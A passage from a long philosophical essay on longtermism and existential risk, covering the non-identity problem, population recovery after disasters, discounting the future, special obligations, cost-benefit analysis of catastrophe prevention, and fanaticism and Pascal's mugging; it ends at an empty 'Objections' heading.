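Trajectory changes raise a separate difficulty because most of them also alter who will exist. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, and any large reform affects who meets whom and when. After a few generations, the population may not include anyone who would have existed without the reform. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. If a careless policy leaves people in the year 2500 with lives that are poor but worth living, and none of them would have existed under a better policy, it is hard to say whom the careless policy has harmed.

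Suppose a reform lowers each present person's welfare by 1 unit, and as a result 10^20 later people live at level 9 instead of a completely different 10^20 people living at level 8. On what Thomas calls a narrow view, people ought to reject the reform, because it makes present people worse off and none of the later people at level 8 could have been better off. On a wide view, better lives count as an improvement even if different people live them, so the reform is overwhelmingly worthwhile.

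The treaties, constitutions and rules for space that Forethought hopes to improve would all change who is born. Someone who uses a narrow view to reject the argument about extinction therefore has to give up most of the case for these projects too. This is hard to accept, because most people think it would be wrong to leave a ruined planet to our descendants even if the ruin affected which descendants we had. That judgement supports a wide view, but it doesn't establish the total view because it compares populations of similar size.

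Miserable lives are an exception, because people who have them have a complaint about having been created. Even narrow views can therefore favour replacing these people with different people who have good lives. Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the asymmetry would support work to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. On these views, a permanent tyranny over miserable people would be a disaster, even though a painless end to humanity might not be.

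### Whether the population would recover

People who accept the total view can justify prioritising the prevention of extinction over that of smaller disasters only if they also assume that the survivors of smaller disasters would eventually repopulate the world. Alexandrie and Eden examine this assumption using three standard models of how people decide to have children.

One way to compare disasters is to divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost by the share of present lives that would be lost. On this approach, if governments already spend their safety budgets so that an extra dollar saves as many present lives from one danger as from another, a donor who cares about all generations should work on the dangers with the highest ratio. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1.

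In the first model, social customs determine how many children people want. A disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, for as long as those customs last. The ratio of the share of future people lost to the share of people killed is 1 for disasters of every size, so extinction has no special priority. This also reverses Parfit's ranking, because killing 99% of people would remove 99% of the future population, leaving only 1% to be lost if the rest were killed.

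The second model follows Thomas Malthus. Natural resources limit the population, so after a disaster each survivor has more land and income, and people have larger families until the population returns to its old limit. Disasters short of extinction then have a ratio below 1, as Parfit's argument requires. But the model also implies that permanently increasing resources would permanently increase the population.

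The third, the Barro-Becker model, is the one economists use most to study how economic conditions affect modern birth rates. A disaster makes workers scarce and raises wages, which lets people afford more children but also makes it more expensive to take time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than about 13%, while a larger loss grows over time. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* gives the highest ratio of eventual to initial loss as just under 2.4, for a disaster that kills about 35% of people and eventually leaves the population more than 80% smaller. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this supports only the conclusion that some work on smaller risks could be more cost-effective than work on extinction.

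Their more general argument concerns disasters that destroy people and wealth together. If a war kills half of humanity and destroys half of its factories and other capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages and family sizes stay the same, so the population remains half as large.

The reverse also holds. If a donor saves a life with bednets for $5,000 and adds the $40,000 of capital that goes with an average person, the larger population could also be permanent. Using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^24 future people, $100 spent this way adds

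(100/45,000) × 10^24/(8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.8 × 10^11

lives. This is over 1,000 times their estimate for work on pandemics, though only about a quarter of their estimate for work on AI.

The calculation combines assumptions that don't fit together well. The estimate of 10^24 relies on futures in which people fill the Solar System or the galaxy. But the population of a full galaxy depends on its resources, so an extra person alive today would make little difference to it. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that futures limited by resources might contain most of the possible value, and so could decide the calculation even if they are unlikely. This gives someone who believes in very large futures a good reason to keep preventing extinction as the top priority. It is a much weaker reason for someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth with small families, because a war that kills a third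 of humanity may then do lasting damage of the same order as extinction.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

On the total view, adding lives makes the world better only if those lives are good on balance, which is uncertain for the far future. Pessimists often start with animals. People now kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in cramped sheds. If their suffering counts, the growth of human population and wealth has made the world much worse in at least one way. A civilisation with digital minds could cause suffering on a far larger scale if it copied conscious workers by the billion and gave them no rights. Future powers might also torture minds to threaten their enemies.

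MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, replies that people often do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Most suffering is a side effect of something else people want, and richer societies with better technology should find it easier to avoid. People who can grow meat without animals, for instance, have little reason to keep factory farms. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz also concluded in a 2018 essay that preventing extinction has positive expected value. The sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis is much less sure in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022).

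These are judgements about what future people will want, and no data could settle them. MacAskill's argument seems right about deliberate cruelty but is less reassuring about indifference, which is enough to produce factory farms and could last if the victims have no power.

The answer also depends on how much suffering matters relative to happiness. In the variation where one later life in ten is at −8, happiness totals 7.2 × 10^20 units and suffering totals 0.8 × 10^20, so Survival is clearly good if a unit of each counts equally. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as one of happiness, Survival is worse than Extinction. If the worst futures are 100 times as bad as the good ones are good, even a 1-in-100 chance of them cancels the entire expected benefit of surviving.

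Uncertainty alone weakens the argument less. If there is a 55% chance of a good future and a 45% chance of an equally bad one, survival is worth a tenth as much as it would be if a good future were certain. A tenth of 10^16 lives is still 10^15. The argument fails only if the good and bad outcomes, weighted by probability, almost exactly balance, or if the bad outweigh the good. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might still refuse this gamble and consider extinction safer.

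#### Keeping the option to choose later

Bostrom argues for survival without forecasting whether the future will be good. He thinks people today may be badly confused about what is valuable and may be unable to imagine the best futures. If humanity survives, later people can learn more and choose better, so survival has what economists call option value. They could also let humanity end if they discovered that the future would be bad, but extinction can't be undone if the future would have been good.

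Suppose half of possible futures are worth 100 and half are worth −100, so survival is worth nothing on average. If later people would prevent one in five of the bad futures, the average rises to 10. But if the bad futures are worth −200, preventing one in five of them only raises the average from −50 to −30. This option value always counts in favour of survival, but it may be too small to make survival better than extinction.

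The worst futures are the least likely to contain people willing and able to end them. A cruel dictator wouldn't want to, and a society convinced that its digital workers feel nothing would see no reason to. If many groups were competing for resources, each might want to stop but be unable to do so alone. Bostrom recognises this problem when he says that humanity needs more knowledge, better coordination and more powerful technology, and must get them without corrupting its values. Option value is therefore a strong argument for a future in which people remain free, informed and decent, but only a weak one for survival regardless of who holds power.

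### Reasons that do not count added lives

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad for reasons unrelated to the number of lives it prevents. Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, describes the human future as a network of projects shared across generations, including the search for a more just society, scientific knowledge and the arts. People also hope that their grandchildren will be able to have grandchildren. Adams compares this shared project to a single life, whose shape and continuity matter as well as the quality of each moment.

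In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out, but no one will die early. He expects many people would lose interest in finding cures for cancer, reforming institutions or writing books. If he is right, much of what gives present lives meaning depends on other people living later. A person-affecting view can count the absence of future people as a harm to existing people, but only to the extent that it makes their lives worse.

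In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacities for thought, morality and art. Valuing something this way means wanting it to continue, but not necessarily wanting as much of it as possible. Someone who loves a language can want people to go on speaking it without caring whether it has ten million speakers or a billion.

The duty to hand on what earlier generations built, which Bostrom also lists, is the weakest of these reasons. Many ancestors hoped their descendants would keep their religion or their empire, and few people feel bound by those hopes. The duty seems to apply only to the parts of the inheritance that people today still have reason to value, so it relies on something like Adams's or Frick's view.

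All of these reasons apply even if happy lives add no value, but they don't grow in proportion to population. A humanity of one billion people could carry on its projects about as well as one that filled the galaxy, so the difference between 10^16 and 10^52 lives hardly matters on Adams's or Frick's view. Thomas similarly argues that if the continuation of humanity matters in this way, people may have a duty to choose survival, but not to sacrifice nearly as much for it as the total view would demand. These reasons can make extinction much worse than the deaths it involves, but they can't justify valuing a 10^-8 reduction in its probability above saving a village.

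### What members of the public think

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess that most people would see the difference between peace and 99% dead as greater than the difference between 99% and 100% dead. They replaced Parfit's wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll in the second outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences was greater.

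Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the scenario. The first was the basic version. In the second, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in the third it made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fifth, they read that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

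| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the immediate victims and overlooked the long-run consequences, which would explain the reminder's large effect. The evidence about victims is less consistent, because the difference between sterility and the basic version was not statistically significant in the American sample. The last column is based on only 28 and 37 people, recruited through groups already concerned with the subject.

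The utopia version can't show that people accept the total view. Participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so someone who agreed with Adams would have as much reason to choose the second difference as someone counting lives. In a separate American sample, participants were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that reflection leads people to that view, since high and low scorers may differ in many other ways.

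Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked similar questions in the United States and China. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% of people said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two reasons are closer to Adams's idea of a shared project than to a sum of future happiness.

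When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked reducing extinction risk against seven other aims, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% to deserve first place. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change where they ranked extinction among other problems. A short course in expected-value reasoning didn't change their priorities either.

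## Discounting the future and the claims of people alive now

Governments usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. If they applied even a low yearly discount to lives, nearly all the value of preventing extinction would disappear. At 1% a year, one life now counts as much as about 21,000 lives (1.01^1000) in a thousand years. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, spread evenly over a billion years, comes to ten million lives a year. Discounted at 1%, the total is equivalent to a billion lives now, so lowering existential risk by 10^-8 would be worth ten lives instead of 100 million.

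### What goes into a discount rate

Economists often set the rate with a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the lowest yearly return that would justify giving up consumption today for more later. Pure time preference is δ, the growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

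If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If η is 2, an extra dollar will then do them about a fiftieth as much good as it would do people now. Provided people do get richer, this is a sound reason to discount money but not lives, because a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one. So δ is the parameter that matters for an argument about extinction.

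In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves compares the values several economists have used. The last column, calculated from her rates, gives the value today of preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years.

| Economist | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Stern, 2007 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $250,000 |
| William Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $7,600 |
| Martin Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,900 |

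Stern and Nordhaus disagreed sharply about how fast the world should cut its emissions, and Greaves traces almost all of this disagreement to their different discount rates.

The Stern Review sets δ at 0.1% to account for the yearly risk of extinction, not to favour earlier benefits. A benefit that arrives after extinction helps nobody, so this is an ordinary expected-value adjustment. Thorstad's model of background risk already includes it, and adding 0.1% to δ in that model would count the same risk twice. A fixed rate also can't represent a project that makes extinction less likely, because such a project lowers the rate.

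### The case against pure time preference

Parfit argued against pure time preference in *Reasons and Persons*, and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in a 1992 paper, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They accepted that people often have good reasons to give later effects less weight, for example because predictions about the distant future may be wrong or because later generations may be richer. But these reasons don't always apply, so they thought people should allow for each one directly instead of using the date as a rough substitute. Predictions about faraway places are often less reliable too, but nobody proposes discounting effects according to how far away they are.

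Greaves reports a further argument from Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would be slightly better in the next, and the choice would affect nobody else. The later life is better for Sarah and worse for nobody, so it should be the better outcome, but a positive δ can make it count as worse.

Pure time preference also gives odd results for the past. If a 1% rate runs in both directions, one death in 1026 was as bad as about 21,000 deaths now. If it applies only to the future, people will disagree just because they live at different times. Suppose a government can save either one life in 100 years or two lives in 200 years. At 1% a year, the earlier life counts 2.7 times as much as each later one, so the government saves the one. People living in 200 years, who no longer discount either date, will wish it had saved the two. Greaves considers this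 less serious than making a plan that people can expect to reverse halfway through, but the government could still foresee the regret.

One defence of δ is that people are impatient in their own lives and a democratic government should respect their preferences. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, accepts that an individual's impatience may deserve some respect, because satisfying people's preferences may be good in itself. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a choice between generations, because the people who want the early benefit are not the ones who lose the later one.

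A better defence of δ is that without it the present generation would have to give up too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, people would have to save over two-thirds of their income for later generations who would be richer than they are. Greaves lists ways to avoid this result while keeping δ at zero, such as a higher η, which makes extra consumption for rich descendants less valuable. That is a good answer to the problem of saving, but it has much less force against Bostrom's argument, which concerns the loss of future lives rather than of extra consumption.

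Some economists also want a positive δ because the total value of an endless future may be infinite, which makes such futures hard to compare. Partha Dasgupta replied that an arbitrarily small δ would be enough. Greaves gives the example of 10^-100% a year, which would make no noticeable difference over a billion years.

#### What the experts think

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on discounting. The experts' most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1% (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by*, 2018). Most did not follow Ramsey's simple formula when recommending an overall rate, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp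 and Freeman, 2023) found strong support for 2% among philosophers as well, although only 29 took part (University of Copenhagen, *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*).

Agreement on 2% is useful for climate policy over the next century, but it settles little about the far future. One life now is worth one life in a thousand years if we use the most common answer for δ, 147 lives if we use the median, and 56,000 if we use the mean.

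Someone who is unsure which rate is right might average them, but the result depends on the method. Weitzman proposed averaging the weights the rates imply. If a δ of zero and a δ of 1% are equally likely, lives in a thousand years get just over half the weight of present lives on average, the same as at a constant rate of 0.07%. Even a 10% credence in zero would give them a tenth of the weight of present lives. This would largely preserve the argument about extinction, but Greaves points out that Weitzman gave no fundamental reason for this method. The economist Christian Gollier compared values at the later date and got the opposite result, in which the highest rate dominates. It is also disputed whether people should average over moral views as they do over forecasts.

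### Favouring our own descendants

The usual objection to pure time preference is that people don't matter less because of when they live. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen replies that we can care more about some people without thinking that others matter less. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think everybody else should. In the same way, people may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than later descendants. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship".

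Parfit briefly discussed the idea and rejected it as a basis for ordinary discounting. He thought special relationships do not affect whether someone may inflict a grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would object much more strongly to diverting a runaway trolley towards their own child than towards a stranger.

Parfit's better objection was that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. People owe some concern to everyone, and kinship adds an extra amount that shrinks with each generation, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive now. Mogensen accepts this but denies that the rate has to be constant. A single person who kept changing plans might be irrational, but successive generations are different people with different families, so they needn't agree.

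The comparison with living strangers limits how heavily we can discount future people. At a constant 1.5% a year, the rate Mogensen attributes to Nordhaus (Greaves's table lists 1%), people in 500 years would count 1/1,710 as much as people now. That would be acceptable only if it were also acceptable to value a benefit to one of our own as much as the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight given to future people should never fall below 1/500.

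Many future people will be unrelated to any particular person making the decision. Mogensen answers that decisions about problems such as climate change belong to humanity as a whole, and all later people will be descendants of the present generation as a whole. To show how a group can have such reasons, he imagines two mothers who, only by working together, can save two of three drowning people: their two children and a stranger. Together they have most reason to save both children, although neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Humanity might likewise have a shared reason to favour the next generation. He admits it is unclear who belongs to this group and how its reasons bind individuals.

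Discounting by kinship reduces the value of the far future much less than discounting at a constant rate. A weight of 1/500 makes Bostrom's 10^16 lives count as 2 × 10^13, so a 10^-8 cut in risk is still worth 200,000 lives. With the same weight, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which humanity never leaves the Earth, spending $100 on AI risk would do eight times as much good as spending it on bednets. Mogensen thinks that people are mostly permitted, rather than required, to favour nearer generations. His argument justifies some discounting, but he accepts that it can't rule out very great sacrifices for later generations.

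### Duties and very large stakes

Even if all lives count equally, it doesn't follow that people must do whatever benefits the far future most. Greaves and MacAskill defend a separate claim about duty, called *deontic strong longtermism*, which says that in the most important decisions people face today, they ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future. Their main argument, based on the stakes, is that if one option is enormously better than the others, breaks no serious moral rule and requires relatively little personal sacrifice, people ought to choose it or something nearly as good. They think decisions about how to spend money on doing good now meet these conditions.

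Thorstad lists several objections based on duties and prerogatives. He thinks they are hard to defend if preventing catastrophe is orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. They are more persuasive when combined with doubts about the size of the benefit.

#### Families, citizens and debts

Most people think parents have special obligations to their children, and governments to their citizens. Mogensen observes that by common standards a parent may buy a child an expensive present instead of helping children in extreme poverty, which implies giving their own child hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a stranger. Even a weight of a thousand is small compared with 10^16 lives, so if the large estimates are right, Greaves and MacAskill have a strong reply to appeals to special obligations. But if Thorstad's simple model is right, a tiny cut in this century's existential risk may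 save less than one life in expectation, which would not justify a parent neglecting a child.

Debts are harder to outweigh. Greaves gives the example of a person who owes a company money for work it has done. Many people think the person may not give that money away, even to a charity that would do more good with it. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli has argued that rich people who have gained from unjust institutions owe reparation, so they aren't free to give all their money to whatever cause they like.

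High stakes can justify paying a debt late. Someone who needed the money to stop an epidemic could explain this and pay next year. But if preventing extinction has astronomical value, the debtor will have an equally good excuse next year and may never pay. A longtermist could answer that the best projects will eventually have enough money. Until then, debtors could use the same excuse every year, not only in emergencies, which is a good reason to doubt that high stakes cancel duties of repair.

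#### Adding up small claims

The stakes argument is least convincing to people who deny that small claims always add up. Many would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. The philosopher Emma Curran has used this idea against longtermism. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Each future person therefore has a claim to at most a 1-in-100,000 increase in their chance of a good life, while a person dying now has a claim to be saved. Appealing to the enormous stakes doesn't answer this objection, because the stakes are enormous only if the weak claims add up.

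However, bednets also save lives through small changes in probability. If a net costs $5 and $4,000 worth of nets saves a life, each net has a one in 800 chance of saving a life. That is 125 times the one in 100,000 chance, but many of the people nets help would have survived anyway. Refusing to add up small risks would rule out much sensible public policy. A safety rule that cuts every American's risk of death by one in a million saves about 330 lives, and few people would want a government to abandon it to rescue one trapped miner. Limits on aggregation may favour people in immediate danger, but they are less helpful in choosing between two programmes that both reduce risk.

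#### How much people must give up

Many philosophers think people have a personal prerogative, a permission to give their own lives and families some priority even when they could do more good elsewhere. Without one, people might be morally required to give up nearly all their time and money. Under the stakes argument, people can have prerogatives, but these matter less when the stakes are very high. This fits what people expect in wartime, though a war usually ends within a few years and the demand to protect the far future might last a lifetime.

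The argument is stronger when it concerns where people give rather than how much. Someone who has already decided to donate $100 pays the same amount whichever charity gets it, so a prerogative to protect their own interests gives them little reason to choose the charity that does less good, unless supporting a particular cause is an important part of their life.

### Whether the stakes could excuse harm

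In his 2021 essay *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer warned that focusing on existential risk can make every other problem look tiny and seem to justify almost anything that might help humanity survive. He compared this with how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of the future to justify their crimes, though he didn't suggest that current longtermists would support atrocities. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the same charge more forcefully that year, citing Bostrom's description of the world wars as "mere ripples".

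Torres uses an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. An American president learns that an unknown person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. If 10^16 lives are at stake, removing this risk saves 10^10 lives in expectation, about 120 times the population of Germany, so a president who looked only at this calculation would destroy Germany to stop the weapon.

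Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't support this conclusion, because it covers only choices that break no serious moral rule, such as paying for an asteroid survey. But if very high stakes can outweigh special obligations and prerogatives, they can plausibly outweigh a rule against killing too. Suppose the rule forbids killing unless it saves at least a million times as many people. The president may not destroy Germany if 10^16 lives are at stake, but may do so if the number is 10^24, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, because the ratio is then about 12 billion to one. Only a rule without exceptions would hold whatever the estimate. A longtermist who accepts such a rule has to explain why other duties give way when this one doesn't.

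There are also practical reasons against the attack. It might start a much larger nuclear war, and people who have committed mass murder for the sake of the future have usually been wrong about the benefits. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns against justifying harmful acts with simple calculations of their good consequences. These reasons should convince a careful longtermist, but Singer's worry also applies to powerful people who adopt the goal and ignore the warnings. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future.

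### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They rely on the value of a statistical life, which American agencies already use to assess safety rules. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to reduce small risks, or from how much extra they earn for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

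To see how large the benefit could be, suppose a programme cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, the programme is worth

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley make more cautious assumptions. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so if one occurs, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of ten years.

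| Assumption added | Value of a 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, $10 million per life | $3.3 trillion |
| Five people in nine die | $1.8 trillion |
| $7 million per life | $1.3 trillion |
| 7% yearly discount for ten years | $650 billion |

With slightly different rounding, Shulman and Thornley get $646 billion. They expect a programme costing less than $400 billion over the decade to achieve at least this cut in risk. It would fund vaccines and protective equipment, a network that checks waste water for new diseases, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive now. Because the benefit comes within ten years, even a 7% discount rate only halves it, so the argument hardly depends on the dispute about δ.

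Whether the programme is worth funding depends much more on the size of the risk and on whether the programme would work. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.062 percentage points, a thirtieth of the total. If the true risk is a tenth as high, the programme has to remove a third of it to break even. Their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction rests on a judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds consistent with what we know. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but no trial could show which is right.

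Their case for the pandemic measures relies less on judgement. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures are expected to cost.

#### How this differs from a longtermist policy

A strong longtermist government would go further and build refuges where survivors could restart civilisation. Cost-benefit analysis tends to reject these refuges because they would save few people alive today. The government would also pay for safety measures too expensive to be worthwhile for the present generation. It would give less priority to nuclear war, because Ord thinks a full-scale war is much more likely to kill billions than to cause an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think such a government might have to cut pensions,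 medical care and the arts, and that voters would not tolerate it.

They argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures come first and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects over 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances reduces the total by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

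Shulman and Thornley would also fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for later generations' sake. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. They advise longtermists to persuade people to pay more if they can, but not to press governments to go beyond what citizens want.

For a longtermist, though, a small difference in risk can still matter a great deal. If the more ambitious policy cut existential risk by another hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 10^12 of Bostrom's 10^16 lives in expectation. A longtermist can therefore justify the compromise only by appealing to respect for other citizens or to the judgement that governments won't do more.

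#### What critics can dispute

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals in a society that carries on without them. That value may be a poor guide to a catastrophe that kills most people, and could even be too low, because the survivors would lose their families and much of what made their lives good. The programme might also do harm that its budget doesn't include, such as delaying useful technology. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures they recommend.

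A programme that passes a cost-benefit test also isn't necessarily the best way to help people alive today. Cutting the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still four times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for saving a life with bednets. A government that puts its own citizens first may have good reason to fund the whole programme. But a donor who cares equally about everyone alive now, and not at all about later generations, should choose bednets unless parts of the programme save lives for much less than the average cost.

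## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

On Bostrom's larger estimate of the number of future lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^-20) is worth 10^30 lives, although such a cut would almost certainly change nothing. By the same calculation, a cut of 10^-40 is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain good. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in probability short of zero. The total view sets no limit, since each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

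### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the best-known example in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days, so the expected gain is

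10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days.

Pascal maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

Baumann (2009) objects that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has fixed the probability, so the mugger can always name a large enough prize. Pascal might do better to give each promise its own probability. Earlier in the dialogue he reasons this way about money, giving a tenfold repayment one chance in 1,000 and a 2,000-fold repayment a much lower chance. If his confidence fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no offer would tempt him.

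That defence works well against a stranger who can make up any number, but less well when evidence supports the size of the prize. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour has the mugger cite research on existential risk instead of claiming magic powers. Pascal checks the research and accepts that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. Handing over his wallet would then do more expected good than saving one life if it had more than a 10^-16 chance of preventing extinction.

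### Fifty thousand attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem isn't limited to expected value. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

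| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises it accepts them all and almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looks excellent, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choice must accept at least one of these:

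- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The last ticket really is better than the first, and a similar series could justify giving up any certain good.
- **Timidity.** At some point a slight fall in probability is so important that no increase in the prize can make up for it.
- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize will always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these slight falls leads from certainty to any chance above zero. If "better than" is also transitive, the final long shot is better than the original certainty, so the theory is reckless.

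Intransitive preferences are a problem in practice because someone who prefers each new ticket to the previous one, but the first ticket to the last, could pay to get the first one back and then start trading again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour intransitivity as a solution, though they think the paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that recklessness is the least bad choice. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 10^-100, of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities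 are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are certainly mistakes, but people who are wrong to ignore a 1% chance might still be right to ignore a chance of 10^-100.

His argument about scale is stronger. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no such chance is better than saving 1,000 for certain. Multiplying the numbers of people in the first comparison by 1,000 reverses the ranking, even though the odds and proportions stay the same. To avoid this, they could say that a one-in-a-million chance is never better than a certain good, however small. But then there must be two probabilities,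 as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to care about irrelevant facts. If happy lives add less value when many others have existed, the best use of a donation today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

#### Objections

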